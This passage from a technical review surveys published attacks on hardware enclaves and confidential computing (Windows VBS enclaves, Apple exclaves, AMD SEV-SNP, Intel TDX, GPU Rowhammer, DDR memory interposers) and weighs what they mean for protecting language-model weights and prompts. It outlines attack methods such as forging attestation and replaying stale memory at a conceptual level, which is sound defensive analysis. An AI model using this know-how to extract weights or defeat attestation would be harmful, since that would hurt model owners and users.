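| CVE-2026-20938 | Unchecked pointer | Attacker gains privileges | Low | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-20876 | Write past the end of a buffer | Attacker gains privileges | High | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-20819 | Unchecked pointer | Information leaks | Low | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-20935 | Unchecked pointer | Information leaks | None | STAR Labs |
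| CVE-2026-23670 | Unchecked pointer | Attacker bypasses a security feature | High | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-32220 | Faulty access control | Attacker bypasses a security feature | Some | Rapid7 |
| CVE-2026-83498 (SmartScreen) | Unchecked pointer | Attacker gains privileges | Low | Lutra Security |
| CVE-2026-83501 | Read past the end of a buffer | Information leaks | Low | Action1 |

Five of the eight involve pointers that the enclave wrongly trusted. In March 2025, Watson published Microsoft's advice on avoiding such mistakes, though some of the faulty code may be older than the advice.

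Nobody can calculate a bug rate from these numbers without also knowing how much enclave code exists and how thoroughly researchers have examined it. A single exploit proves that there was one way into one version of one enclave, but not how many others remain. Even a list of eight depends on how many people were looking and how hard. An enclave with no published flaws may be well written, or nobody may have tried to break it.

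Microsoft invented VBS enclaves and wrote both the SmartScreen and Edge ones, yet it got the pointer checks wrong in both. Outflank points out that Windows leaves these checks to each enclave's developer, and that developers write them in different ways. A company that put a decoder in a VBS enclave would have to write these checks too, probably with less experience than Microsoft.

### Old versions with valid signatures

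Even after an enclave is fixed, an attacker can load an old, vulnerable copy on an updated PC. Windows requires an enclave to have a suitable signature, but a signature proves who approved the file, not that it is free of known bugs. The old copy is still correctly signed, so Windows can still load it. Outflank presented an attack in 2025 that used this method to exploit a flaw with a 2023 vulnerability number.

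Windows has had the same problem with drivers. *Bring Your Own Trusted Caller (BYOTC)* (Li, 2026) describes the well-known technique of loading a legitimate driver with a known flaw to gain control of the kernel. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of vulnerable drivers to make this harder, and volunteers maintain a public catalogue of them.

Microsoft's September update includes a policy that stops the old, vulnerable version of the SmartScreen enclave from loading on patched PCs. But The Hacker News reports that Windows has no general blocklist for vulnerable enclaves like the one it has for drivers. Unless Microsoft creates one, it will have to remember to block each old enclave individually.

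How much an attacker gains from loading an old enclave depends on where the secrets are. A newly loaded copy doesn't contain the data in a running copy's memory, and Outflank tried and failed to read one enclave's memory from another. An old SmartScreen enclave loaded into a different program would therefore not contain the password information that LSASS had passed to its own copy, and an attacker could use it mainly as a place to hide.

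The risk is greater for a decoder because its encrypted weights stay on the device between uses. If an old version of the decoder can still obtain the key, an attacker can start that version, let it decrypt the weights and then exploit its known bug to copy them. Updating the decoder on honest users' devices does not prevent this. The company has to stop giving the key to old versions, for example by removing their measurements from the list that its key server accepts. If the device unlocks the weights without contacting a server, it has to enforce a minimum version itself. Neither measure protects weights that an attacker has already copied.

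Refusing old versions also means turning away some customers. CyberLink's PowerDVD, a video player for PCs, used Intel's SGX to protect the keys that decrypt Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, many SGX fixes required an update to the PC's BIOS, the software that starts the machine, and making every customer install one was impractical. PowerDVD therefore accepted PCs with known vulnerabilities. Researchers ran it on an outdated PC, extracted that machine's attestation keys, and used them to extract the disc keys.

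A company that ships weights to millions of devices would face much the same choice. It could block outdated devices and annoy their owners, or accept them and let a determined attacker pick the weakest one. As with disc keys, somebody has to extract the weights only once before everyone can have a copy.

### Apple's exclaves

Stefan Esser's team used the same general approach to break into Apple's exclaves, according to the talk summary for the forthcoming security conference Black Hat Asia that Tsai quotes. The team started from one bug in a service that runs in an exclave, which gave them a foothold on older devices. An AI agent working in the team's test environment then searched for more bugs until the team could run code on the newest devices too.

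The team also combined bugs to move from one exclave to the next. Apple's division of its trusted code into compartments gave some protection, since the team had to find more than one bug, but less than it would have if bugs were scarce. If AI agents make bugs easier to find, each extra compartment will delay an attacker less.

The team eventually targeted the light that shows when a camera is on. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can wire a separate light to the camera so that software cannot use the camera without turning on the light. The MacBook Neo's indicator is a patch of pixels on the screen, so it depends on an exclave instead.

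Esser plans to explain what it takes to tamper with these indicators, but doesn't claim in the summary that the team can turn one off at will. The summary also omits the name of the vulnerable service, the initial access an attacker needs and whether Apple has fixed the bugs. The evidence is enough to conclude that exclaves on current devices contain exploitable flaws, but not to judge how difficult the attack would be outside a research environment or whether it exposes the recordings and face data that exclaves handle.

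In Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?*, Esser modified an exclave component to act as if an attacker had broken into it. The modified component then passed bad data to the Secure Kernel, the microkernel that runs the exclaves.

The Secure Kernel reads a number from an address supplied by the exclave and uses six bits of it to choose an entry in a table of functions. Six bits can represent 64 positions, but the table in Esser's published memory dump has room for only 26 entries (2,288 bytes at 88 bytes each). The kernel doesn't check whether the requested position exists, so when Esser requested an entry beyond the end of the table, the kernel treated unrelated data as a function address and crashed.

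Esser believes that an attacker can't use this bug to take over the kernel. The data after the table is text and zeros, none of which forms an address the attacker could control. The experiment therefore shows only a way to crash the system from inside an exclave. Esser's broader criticism is that the kernel appears to trust its exclaves in this part of the code and lacks some standard defences, such as loading at an unpredictable address.

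The result appears to conflict with Mac OTAKARA's report that Apple has formally verified the microkernel. A proof may cover only certain properties, apply to a different version from the one Esser tested, or hold only if exclaves never pass bad values. Anyone relying on the proof would need to know which of these applies.

A serious flaw in this kernel would matter much more than one in a single exclave, because every exclave depends on it. Windows has a corresponding layer, also called the Secure Kernel, which checks enclaves as they load. Jagt's *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs* describes a previously unknown vulnerability in that layer. A bug of this kind can expose a decoder's weights even if the decoder's own code has no flaws.

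### The decoder's own interface

Most Android phones would have to rely on TrustZone, whose trusted programs also take requests from the normal world. Chips from Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung generally run different secure-world software, so we can't estimate how many flaws it contains from the number in Windows enclaves or Apple's exclaves. But in all these systems, any trusted program that accepts an address, a length or a command from the normal world has to check it.

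TZ-LLM, the language-model prototype for TrustZone, must make many such checks because it relies on Linux for memory, storage and scheduling. It shuts Linux out of each block of memory before verifying the weights there. If it verified them first, Linux could replace them after the check passed. The same trick defeated Microsoft's first fix for the Edge enclave.

A practical decoder needs functions to load a model, accept a prompt, return the next token and clear the conversation. Each could contain a version of the mistakes above:

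- A host might load the model twice, as Doyensec's attack called the setup function twice, and reach a path that the developers rarely tested.
- The function that accepts a prompt has to be told where the text is and how long it is. If the host can increase the length after the decoder has checked it, the decoder may copy more text than it has room for and overwrite its own memory.
- The function that returns a token writes to an address chosen by the host, so it needs a reliable way to tell that the address is outside the enclave.
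- A host might clear the conversation on one processor core while another is still generating text from it. The decoder could then use memory that it has already wiped or given to something else.

Keeping the list of functions short helps, but two of the Edge enclave's three functions were vulnerable. The amount of code behind each function also matters. Edge's enclave does little besides encrypt and decrypt, while a function that accepts a prompt calls the tokenizer, the memory manager and the code that runs the model. The content of a prompt can make that code fail even when every pointer is correct.

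Developers might try to let only their own app call the decoder. Li explains why this approach is weak in drivers that accept requests only from a trusted program. An attacker can inject code into the trusted program, or start it in a way that leaves the attacker in control, and the driver will then accept the attacker's requests. Caller identity is even less reliable for an enclave designed to withstand a compromised operating system, because the operating system can alter any ordinary app.

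Since Outflank's experiments, Windows has added an option that lets an enclave give up its access to the host program's memory. This limits the harm a hijacked enclave can do to the host program, but it doesn't protect the weights and text inside the enclave.

Attestation wouldn't necessarily reveal a break-in either, because it covers the code at launch and Doyensec's attack changed data in an enclave that was already running. A decoder hijacked this way could still produce a genuine attestation report, and a user's device that checked the report would then encrypt the next prompt for an enclave the attacker controls.

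## Software attacks on server enclaves

A company that runs a language model on a rented server may use a confidential virtual machine to keep the server's operator out. The operator controls the hypervisor and usually the BIOS firmware. AMD and Intel both tell customers they don't have to trust the BIOS, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde point out in *FABRICKED* (2026).

Researchers have repeatedly broken into server enclaves using only software and the access an operator would have. Their attacks target the mechanisms that isolate the enclave, so they would expose a decoder even if its own code had no bugs.

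### A table that has to protect itself

AMD's SEV-SNP records page ownership and permissions in the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which is stored in main memory. To protect the table itself, some of its entries cover the pages that hold it, but those entries are blank when the machine starts. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) describe this as a catch-22 in *RMPocalypse*, because the hardware needs a completed table to protect the table during setup.

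AMD gives that job to the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor on the same chip that runs firmware signed by AMD. If the PSP finishes correctly, the hypervisor can no longer write to the table. *RMPocalypse* corrupted the table during start-up and defeated SEV-SNP on all three generations of AMD processors that support it (Zen 3, 4 and 5).

### Mior

Researchers at ETH Zurich attacked the same moment in a different way. XCA's *Mior* (2026) comes from a group that studies attacks on the connections inside AMD's chips. These connections carry each read or write to main memory or to a device, according to routing settings that the BIOS helps to configure. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the attack proceeds:

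1. A modified BIOS leaves the routing settings unlocked, so the attacker can still change them later.
2. While the PSP fills in the table, the attacker diverts its writes to the memory of a graphics card. The researchers believe that the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card can return them, so start-up finishes without an error.
3. Part of the real table in main memory stays uninitialized, including the entry that should protect the table. The hypervisor can now rewrite the permissions.
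4. The attacker turns on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had it off. The PSP then accepts debug commands to read and write that machine's memory.

Memory encryption doesn't help at the last step because the PSP decrypts the memory. The attack also worked with "ciphertext hiding" turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

In a second test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The PSP then signed attestation reports that described the harmless software. This attack might be worse for a decoder than reading memory, because a key server would release the decryption key for the weights to a program the attacker wrote, and users would send their prompts to it.

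The debugging attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers ran both the debugging and attestation tests on a single AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 server chip, so the attack is very reliable on that chip, but the tests don't show how many others it affects. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but could not test this because they had no setup for changing the BIOS on those chips.

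An attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. A criminal who has broken into a cloud company from outside would struggle to get all three, but the company itself already has them. Schlüter and colleagues argue that they stayed within AMD's threat model, which explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted. Some motherboards won't start with firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, but the researchers note that this check is not part of SEV-SNP and that large cloud providers often have their own motherboards.

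### The same target, attacked in several ways

Mior followed several related attacks, some by the same researchers. Fabricked also diverted the PSP's writes during start-up by exploiting two mistakes together. The PSP did not check that the BIOS had locked the routing settings, and for the PSP's traffic, the chip applied the rules for devices before the rules for main memory.

Fabricked also shows why encryption without an integrity check is weak. The PSP keeps each virtual machine's debug setting in an encrypted page, so an attacker can't simply write "on". But if the attacker overwrites that part of the page with arbitrary data, it decrypts to unpredictable bits, and the debug bit comes out as "on" half the time. The attacker can repeat this until it works, which should take two tries on average. Schlüter and colleagues measured an average of 1.97 tries over 1,006 experiments, and the whole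 process took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The virtual machine couldn't detect the failed tries, and it had already completed its attestation with debugging off.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the chip, such as the one that manages power, to trick the PSP into writing values the attacker controlled. Without changing address routing, *Staleus* (XCA, 2026) made the PSP ignore the main processor's caches, which often hold newer data than main memory. The PSP therefore worked with out-of-date data, and the processor could later overwrite what the PSP had written.

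| Attack | What goes wrong | What the attacker controls | Chips tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | The PSP's writes never reach the ownership table | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Debug access after 1.97 tries on average; forged attestation every time |
| Staleus | The PSP and the main processor see different versions of memory | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | 100% success |
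| Mior | The PSP's writes go to a device that can return them | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Debug access in all 1,000 attempts; forged attestation |

Staleus is the most worrying of the three for a cloud customer because it requires neither a modified BIOS nor particular software in the victim's virtual machine.

AMD accepted Staleus as a vulnerability within its threat model but declined to fix the TEE.fail attack, described in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it requires physical access. Fixing each flaw hasn't removed the underlying weakness, which is that the PSP decides whether the machine is safe and reaches main memory through hardware that untrusted software can partly configure. Mior's researchers describe their flaw as separate from Fabricked and from AMD's fix for it.

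### Skyfall

Mior makes the hardware enforce the wrong rules. Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data left in the processor's cache and doesn't alter the rules.

The L1 data cache, the cache closest to each processor core, can store a piece of data in any of several slots. Checking every slot would take time, so an AMD processor predicts the right one from a "micro-tag", a short hash of the data's address. Two addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the prediction can be wrong. The processor later checks the full address and corrects the error, but it may already have done some work with the wrong data. That work affects how long later instructions take, and an attacker can measure the difference. AMD disclosed a group of flaws of this type, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025.

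*SKYFALL* found that the processor also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for addresses it uses only internally. An attacker can pick an ordinary address with the same micro-tag as one of these addresses and sample data that no ordinary instruction could reach.

A hypervisor can attack a confidential virtual machine by making it fail to start running. By then, the processor has already loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual cleanup. Researchers used this attack to recover the saved contents of the machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. They also recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

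To get the key, the researchers modified the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't make that change, but the researchers say a hypervisor could stop the virtual machine at the right moment with SEV-Step, a tool that runs it one instruction at a time. This seems plausible, but the demonstration is weaker evidence than a complete attack on an unmodified machine would be.

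The encryption key is an especially good target for an attacker who wants a decoder's weights. Llama 3.2 1B's weights take up more than a gigabyte even in 8-bit form, so copying them through a slow leak would take a long time. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes or less, and an attacker who controls the host can use it to decrypt the weights if the host already stores them in encrypted form.

Skyfall also exposed decrypted microcode (the updatable low-level instructions inside the processor) and memory belonging to System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode that firmware uses. Unlike Mior, Skyfall can't change anything or forge an attestation report.

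### Single-stepping on Intel TDX

Intel's TDX has no equivalent of the PSP. It relies on signed Intel software and on code inside the main processor to check that the BIOS has configured the machine correctly. Staleus therefore doesn't apply to it. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test whether Fabricked applies, because Intel doesn't document its memory routing. They cite a review by Google's Project Zero that looked for ways a malicious BIOS could undermine TDX and found none. The reviewers complained about the lack of specifications and source code, so their result is less reassuring than it would be for a more open design.

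Researchers have had more success attacking TDX through timing. A hypervisor shares the processor among several virtual machines, so it has to be able to interrupt them. If it sets a timer precisely enough, it can interrupt a machine after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. Single-stepping doesn't reveal the contents of memory, but it lets an attacker take a side-channel measurement between any two instructions instead of measuring many instructions together.

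Suppose a program compares a secret word with a list of candidates, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can count instructions learns how many letters matched. Text-processing code commonly runs a number of instructions that depends on the text, and Hornetz and colleagues' TDXRay attack targets the tokenizer.

Intel anticipated single-stepping and built a defense into the TDX module, its software layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The module checks for interruptions that come suspiciously soon after the virtual machine resumes. When it detects a possible attack, it lets the virtual machine run a small random number of instructions before returning control to the hypervisor.

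Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth defeated both parts of the countermeasure in *TDXdown* (2024). The module measured elapsed time with a clock that ticks at a constant rate, so the hypervisor could slow down the processor core until one instruction took long enough to look like normal operation. The researchers also found that the countermeasure leaked how many instructions the virtual machine had run, which was enough to attack some digital signature implementations.

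Intel changed the TDX module to stop the first attack. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then presented new techniques for single-stepping TDX and for attacking it through the cache in *TDXploit* (2025). The detector has to tell malicious patterns of interruptions from legitimate ones, and the attacker controls nearly everything about the pattern. A new detection rule may therefore only delay the next attack. Code whose instructions and memory accesses don't depend on secrets is a more durable defence, because single-stepping it reveals much less.

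None of this gives an attacker the direct control that Mior provides. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues needed a circuit on the memory connection to forge TDX attestation reports. But TDX's software also has ordinary bugs. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports critical flaws in it among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November 2026.

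### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker may also damage a decoder without reading anything. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and rapidly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. A single flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. They saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, though another access pattern might work on those cards.

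Flipping one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five bits hold an exponent. Changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277.

If that weight is in row i and column j of a language model's output matrix W, the score of token i changes by about 3,277 × h_j, where h_j is entry j of the hidden state. With h_j = 0.5, the score rises by more than 1,600. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 10 makes one token about 22,000 times as likely as another. The decoder would therefore produce token i almost every time h_j is positive, whatever the user wrote.

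A single bit flip does less damage to models with 8-bit integer weights. Flipping the highest bit moves a weight by 128 steps out of a range of 255, so the error is large but bounded. An attacker might still distort many weights at once by flipping a bit in one of the scaling factors that convert these integers back to fractions.

The same university group's *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can reach. An ordinary GPU program could then read and write other programs' GPU memory. The researchers combined this access with bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole computer.

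These experiments ran on ordinary GPUs and did not attack NVIDIA's confidential computing. They show that encrypting the traffic between a CPU and a GPU can't guarantee correct weights if the GPU's memory is unreliable. The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, but Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 10% when they turned it on. A decoder could also periodically recompute a checksum of its weights, which requires reading all of them again.

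### Waiting for the fix

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fix for the newest server chips to 26 November, almost four months later, and the fixes for older server chips to December. AMD's target for fixing the embedded version of the newest chips, which manufacturers build into specialised equipment, was April 2026.

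AMD supplies a fix on those dates, but the server's manufacturer then has to build it into a BIOS update, and the operator has to install it. Customers can't install it themselves, and the operator may be the party they distrust.

AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. The attacks became widely known in mid-November, before the Mior platform firmware was due.

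The flaws behind Skyfall involved another kind of delay. AMD originally said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks. It corrected this in November 2026, sixteen months after disclosing the attacks, and announced a third flaw of the same type. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), Google's customers had to patch their own operating system and then stop and start the virtual machine, because a reboot wasn't enough. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had so far fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch.

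Customers can use attestation to reject machines with outdated firmware. AMD's Fabricked bulletin lists the minimum firmware version that the attestation report should show for each server chip, and a key server can refuse to release weights to a machine with anything older. The forgeries in Fabricked and Mior replaced the measurement of the virtual machine's software, so this separate check on the firmware is still worth making. It can't help during the months when researchers and AMD know about a flaw but no fixed version exists.

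AMD's severity rating for Fabricked could also mislead customers deciding how urgently to act. AMD gave it 5.9 out of 10 and counted harm to integrity but none to confidentiality, even though Schlüter and colleagues used the attack to read a virtual machine's memory.

### What applies to a phone or PC

Every enclave needs a trustworthy boot process. TrustZone's protected memory has to be marked out before Android can interfere, and a Windows enclave depends on a hypervisor that loads early. If an attacker controls what runs earlier, later checks may rely on false information, as they did in Mior. A PC owner who wants to copy a model's weights may be able to replace the firmware, as a cloud operator can.

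Phones are better protected against modified firmware because one manufacturer usually controls both the hardware and the firmware and can require a valid signature at every stage of start-up. Schlüter and colleagues expect Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture to require this too. Signed firmware would block an attack that needs a modified BIOS, but not one like Staleus, which changes a badly protected setting after the machine has started.

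Sharing a processor core is risky on any device. Skyfall reads what an enclave leaves in the cache, and *StackWarp* (2026) uses another shared part of AMD's processors to change a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its working data. TrustZone and Apple's exclaves also run on the main processor. Their chips are different, so neither attack transfers directly, but their designers must also clear or separate everything that two programs share. Apple's Secure Enclave avoids much of this problem because it has its own core.

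The success rates measured on servers don't apply to phones or PCs. Mior depends on AMD's ownership table, its security processor and that processor's debug commands, and phones have none of these. Skyfall may matter more for PCs because it originates in the cache and also exposed System Management Mode, which PCs have too. However, the researchers demonstrated it on server processors.

A phone's user also faces different attackers from a cloud customer. A server's operator can prepare the BIOS, restart the machine and repeat an attack many times without anyone noticing. Malware on a phone usually arrives after the device has started and is limited to whatever access it can get. A phone's owner who wants the decoder's weights doesn't have those limits.

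## Attacks by someone who can touch the hardware

A phone's owner can open the case, attach equipment to the circuit board and spend weeks on the attack. A technician in a data centre can do the same to a server, though probably with less time. Both can measure or change the electrical signals directly, so they don't have to find a bug in the enclave's code. Most published attacks of this kind involve watching or altering the traffic between a processor and its memory. One recent attack instead used a small probe held close to the processor to recover words from a language model.

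### Recognising repeated values

Intel's server enclaves encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block it calculates

C = E_K(P ⊕ M) ⊕ M

where P is the original data, C is the encrypted data, E_K is encryption with a secret key, M is a secret mask that depends on the block's address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits by flipping a bit in one wherever the other has a 1.

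The encryption is deterministic because nothing in this formula changes between writes. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. The mask only makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses.

In a technical paper, Intel (2026) explains that its deterministic memory encryption works best when an attacker sees the encrypted data only once, for example after cutting the power and removing the memory chips. An attacker who keeps watching can build a dictionary for each memory block that matches encrypted values to the original values. AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts deterministically. In a doctoral thesis on server enclaves, Wilke shows that an attacker can learn about the original data just by noticing when an encrypted value changes.

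Suppose a decoder writes each new token's ID number to the same address, and the rest of the 16-byte block never changes. Every " the" then produces the same encrypted block. A watcher could count how often each encrypted value appears and guess the common words first.

Small details of the program would make this easier or harder. If the decoder stores four token numbers in each block, a complete dictionary for one block needs an entry for every combination of four tokens, about 2.7 × 10^20 in all. The key-value cache is also a poor target, because its contents depend on the whole conversation so far and seldom repeat at the same address.

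Encryption also leaves memory addresses readable. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues extracted detailed access patterns from an enclave by monitoring the wires between the processor and its memory. They could see only requests for data that was not already in the processor's caches. They report that Intel acknowledged the attack was valid and that other enclave designs also leave addresses unencrypted. These patterns matter for a decoder because the tokenizer's lookups depend on the text.

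### From a dictionary to an attestation key

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University have twice used repeated values to build a working attack. The first, WireTap, used a passive interposer, which only observes, to extract an attestation key from Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. It worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

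In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from the same group published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory. They note that earlier work had put the cost of watching memory traffic at around $170,000. They again spent less than $1,000 and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron to assemble the equipment.

Chuang and colleagues' equipment could watch only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to enable TDX or SGX. The attacker must therefore also control the server's operating system. The team used that control to put the data they wanted on the channel they were watching and to pause the enclave at useful moments.

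They aimed at the moment when an enclave signs something. The signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a long-term private key d and a fresh secret number k for each signature. The published signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r·d) / k mod n.

Here z is a hash of the message and n is a publicly known number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s·k − z) / r mod n.

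The software needs k to calculate r. To save time, it first prepares a small table, then looks up one entry for each group of bits in k. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. An observer who can recognise the encrypted form of each entry learns four bits of k from every lookup. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

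That key belonged to a machine with all of Intel's updates. With it, they could sign a report for any SGX or TDX program, on any processor, without running the program in an enclave.

The attack extends to GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications that used a development kit called dstack, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without enclave protection. Chuang and colleagues did not need to break the GPU's own isolation, because they could run the model on an unprotected GPU and send the user the other computer's report.

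Researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers even though ciphertext hiding was turned on. This feature restricts the hypervisor but has no effect on someone monitoring the memory bus. The signing software, from OpenSSL, was also "constant-time", meaning that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret. The Hacker News (2025), reporting on WireTap, explains that deterministic encryption still lets an attacker break constant-time code, because the values it writes repeat. A tokenizer with disguised lookups would have the same problem if it then wrote the resulting token number to memory in a recognisable form.

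An attacker may be able to steal an enclave's secrets without the attestation key. Secret, a blockchain system, protects its contracts with a master key that all of its validators share. Chuang and colleagues took one machine's private key straight from its enclave and used it to get the master key. A company that encrypted its model's weights with the same key on every device would be taking a similar risk.

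Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Software can reduce the leak by putting fresh random data in each block every time it writes one. Intel warns that adding random data only once makes the dictionary larger but doesn't get rid of it.

Protecting a decoder's token numbers this way would take little extra memory. A token number takes four bytes, which leaves 12 bytes of a block for random data, so a 500-token conversation would take 8 kilobytes instead of 2. Developers would also have to find every other place where the program writes a revealing value, including temporary copies that the compiler creates, which could be much harder than padding the token numbers.

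### Old data that still decrypts

Besides watching a server enclave's encrypted memory, an attacker can replay old data, because the processor can't tell whether a block is the latest version. Intel's original SGX for PCs protected against replay but supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to support up to a terabyte on servers.

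Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published in 2025, exploited this on DDR4 servers. Their interposer cost under €50 (KU Leuven, 2025) and could quietly redirect an address to a different part of memory. The researchers captured encrypted data from one SGX enclave and replayed it into an enclave they controlled, which decrypted it (Keysight, 2025). On AMD, they captured the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the malicious machine was legitimate.

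DDR5 uses a different command format, which makes this redirection impractical. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, instead causes the memory module to discard writes. The interposer corrupts the write command and hides the module's error report from the processor. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it back as if it were new.

The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer and can do the rest in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice.

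One missing write is enough to break TDX if the attacker chooses it well. Intel's TDX module manages each confidential virtual machine's page tables, so that neither the hypervisor nor the virtual machine can point them at somebody else's memory. The attack on them has three steps:

1. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine of their own and leaves carefully chosen data in a page of memory.
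2. The TDX module turns that page into a new page table and fills it with empty entries. The interposer drops these writes.
3. The old data is still there, and it decrypts into page-table entries that the attacker wrote. The attacker's machine can now reach any physical address.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time. They then used it in two ways.

The first was to read another customer's virtual machine by switching on its debug mode. As in Fabricked, the attacker has to overwrite the setting without knowing the victim's encryption key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

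1 − 0.5^n.

The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5 = 31/32, or about 97%, after five attempts and 99.9% after ten. Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory in readable form, including a decoder's prompts, key-value cache and weights. The attacker then restores the original encrypted data, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

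The second use was to forge a measurement. The attacker targets their own virtual machine, whose records are encrypted under its own key, so they can write exactly what they want without relying on luck. They replace the measurement of their malicious program with that of a legitimate one, and the TDX module signs a valid report containing the forged measurement. Mior produced false reports on AMD using software alone, but DDRop's researchers say it is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

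| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watches | Extracts an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Reads SGX memory; forges SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches | Extracts an Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP machine |
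| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Reads TDX memory; forges TDX attestation |

DDRop also works against SGX and SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged attestation only for TDX.

### What Intel's integrity modes stop

TDX can run in two modes. The default, "logical integrity", marks each 64-byte line of memory to show whether it belongs to a confidential virtual machine. This helps stop software from reading or corrupting the data, but in this mode Intel does not promise integrity against a physical attacker.

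The optional "cryptographic integrity" mode adds an authentication code to each line. Intel's paper gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. A random change to the data would pass a 28-bit check about once in 268 million attempts. The code also depends on the address and the encryption key, so the processor can detect data that an attacker has moved or written under a different key.

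The code doesn't depend on when the processor wrote the data. If DDRop drops a write, the old data and its old code stay in memory and still match.

| Attack | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising repeated values, as in TEE.fail | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Redirecting addresses, as in Battering RAM | Not stopped | Some additional protection |
| Switching on a victim's debug mode with DDRop | Not stopped | Stopped |
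| Forging the attacker's own measurement with DDRop | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Cryptographic integrity would therefore protect an already running decoder from the debug attack. But it wouldn't stop an attacker from starting a false decoder, passing attestation and asking the company's key server for the weights. It also makes the memory somewhat less reliable, because its integrity codes take up space that would otherwise be used to correct errors.

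Freshness would stop both of DDRop's attacks, and Apple's Secure Enclave has had it for years. But the enclave's tree of changing numbers covers only a small region of memory. A server may have a terabyte of memory, and a decoder reads all its weights for every token. A designer might reasonably leave the weights out of such a tree, since they never change, and reserve freshness for page tables, settings and the conversation, but Intel's current modes don't offer this choice.

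### Whether these attacks count

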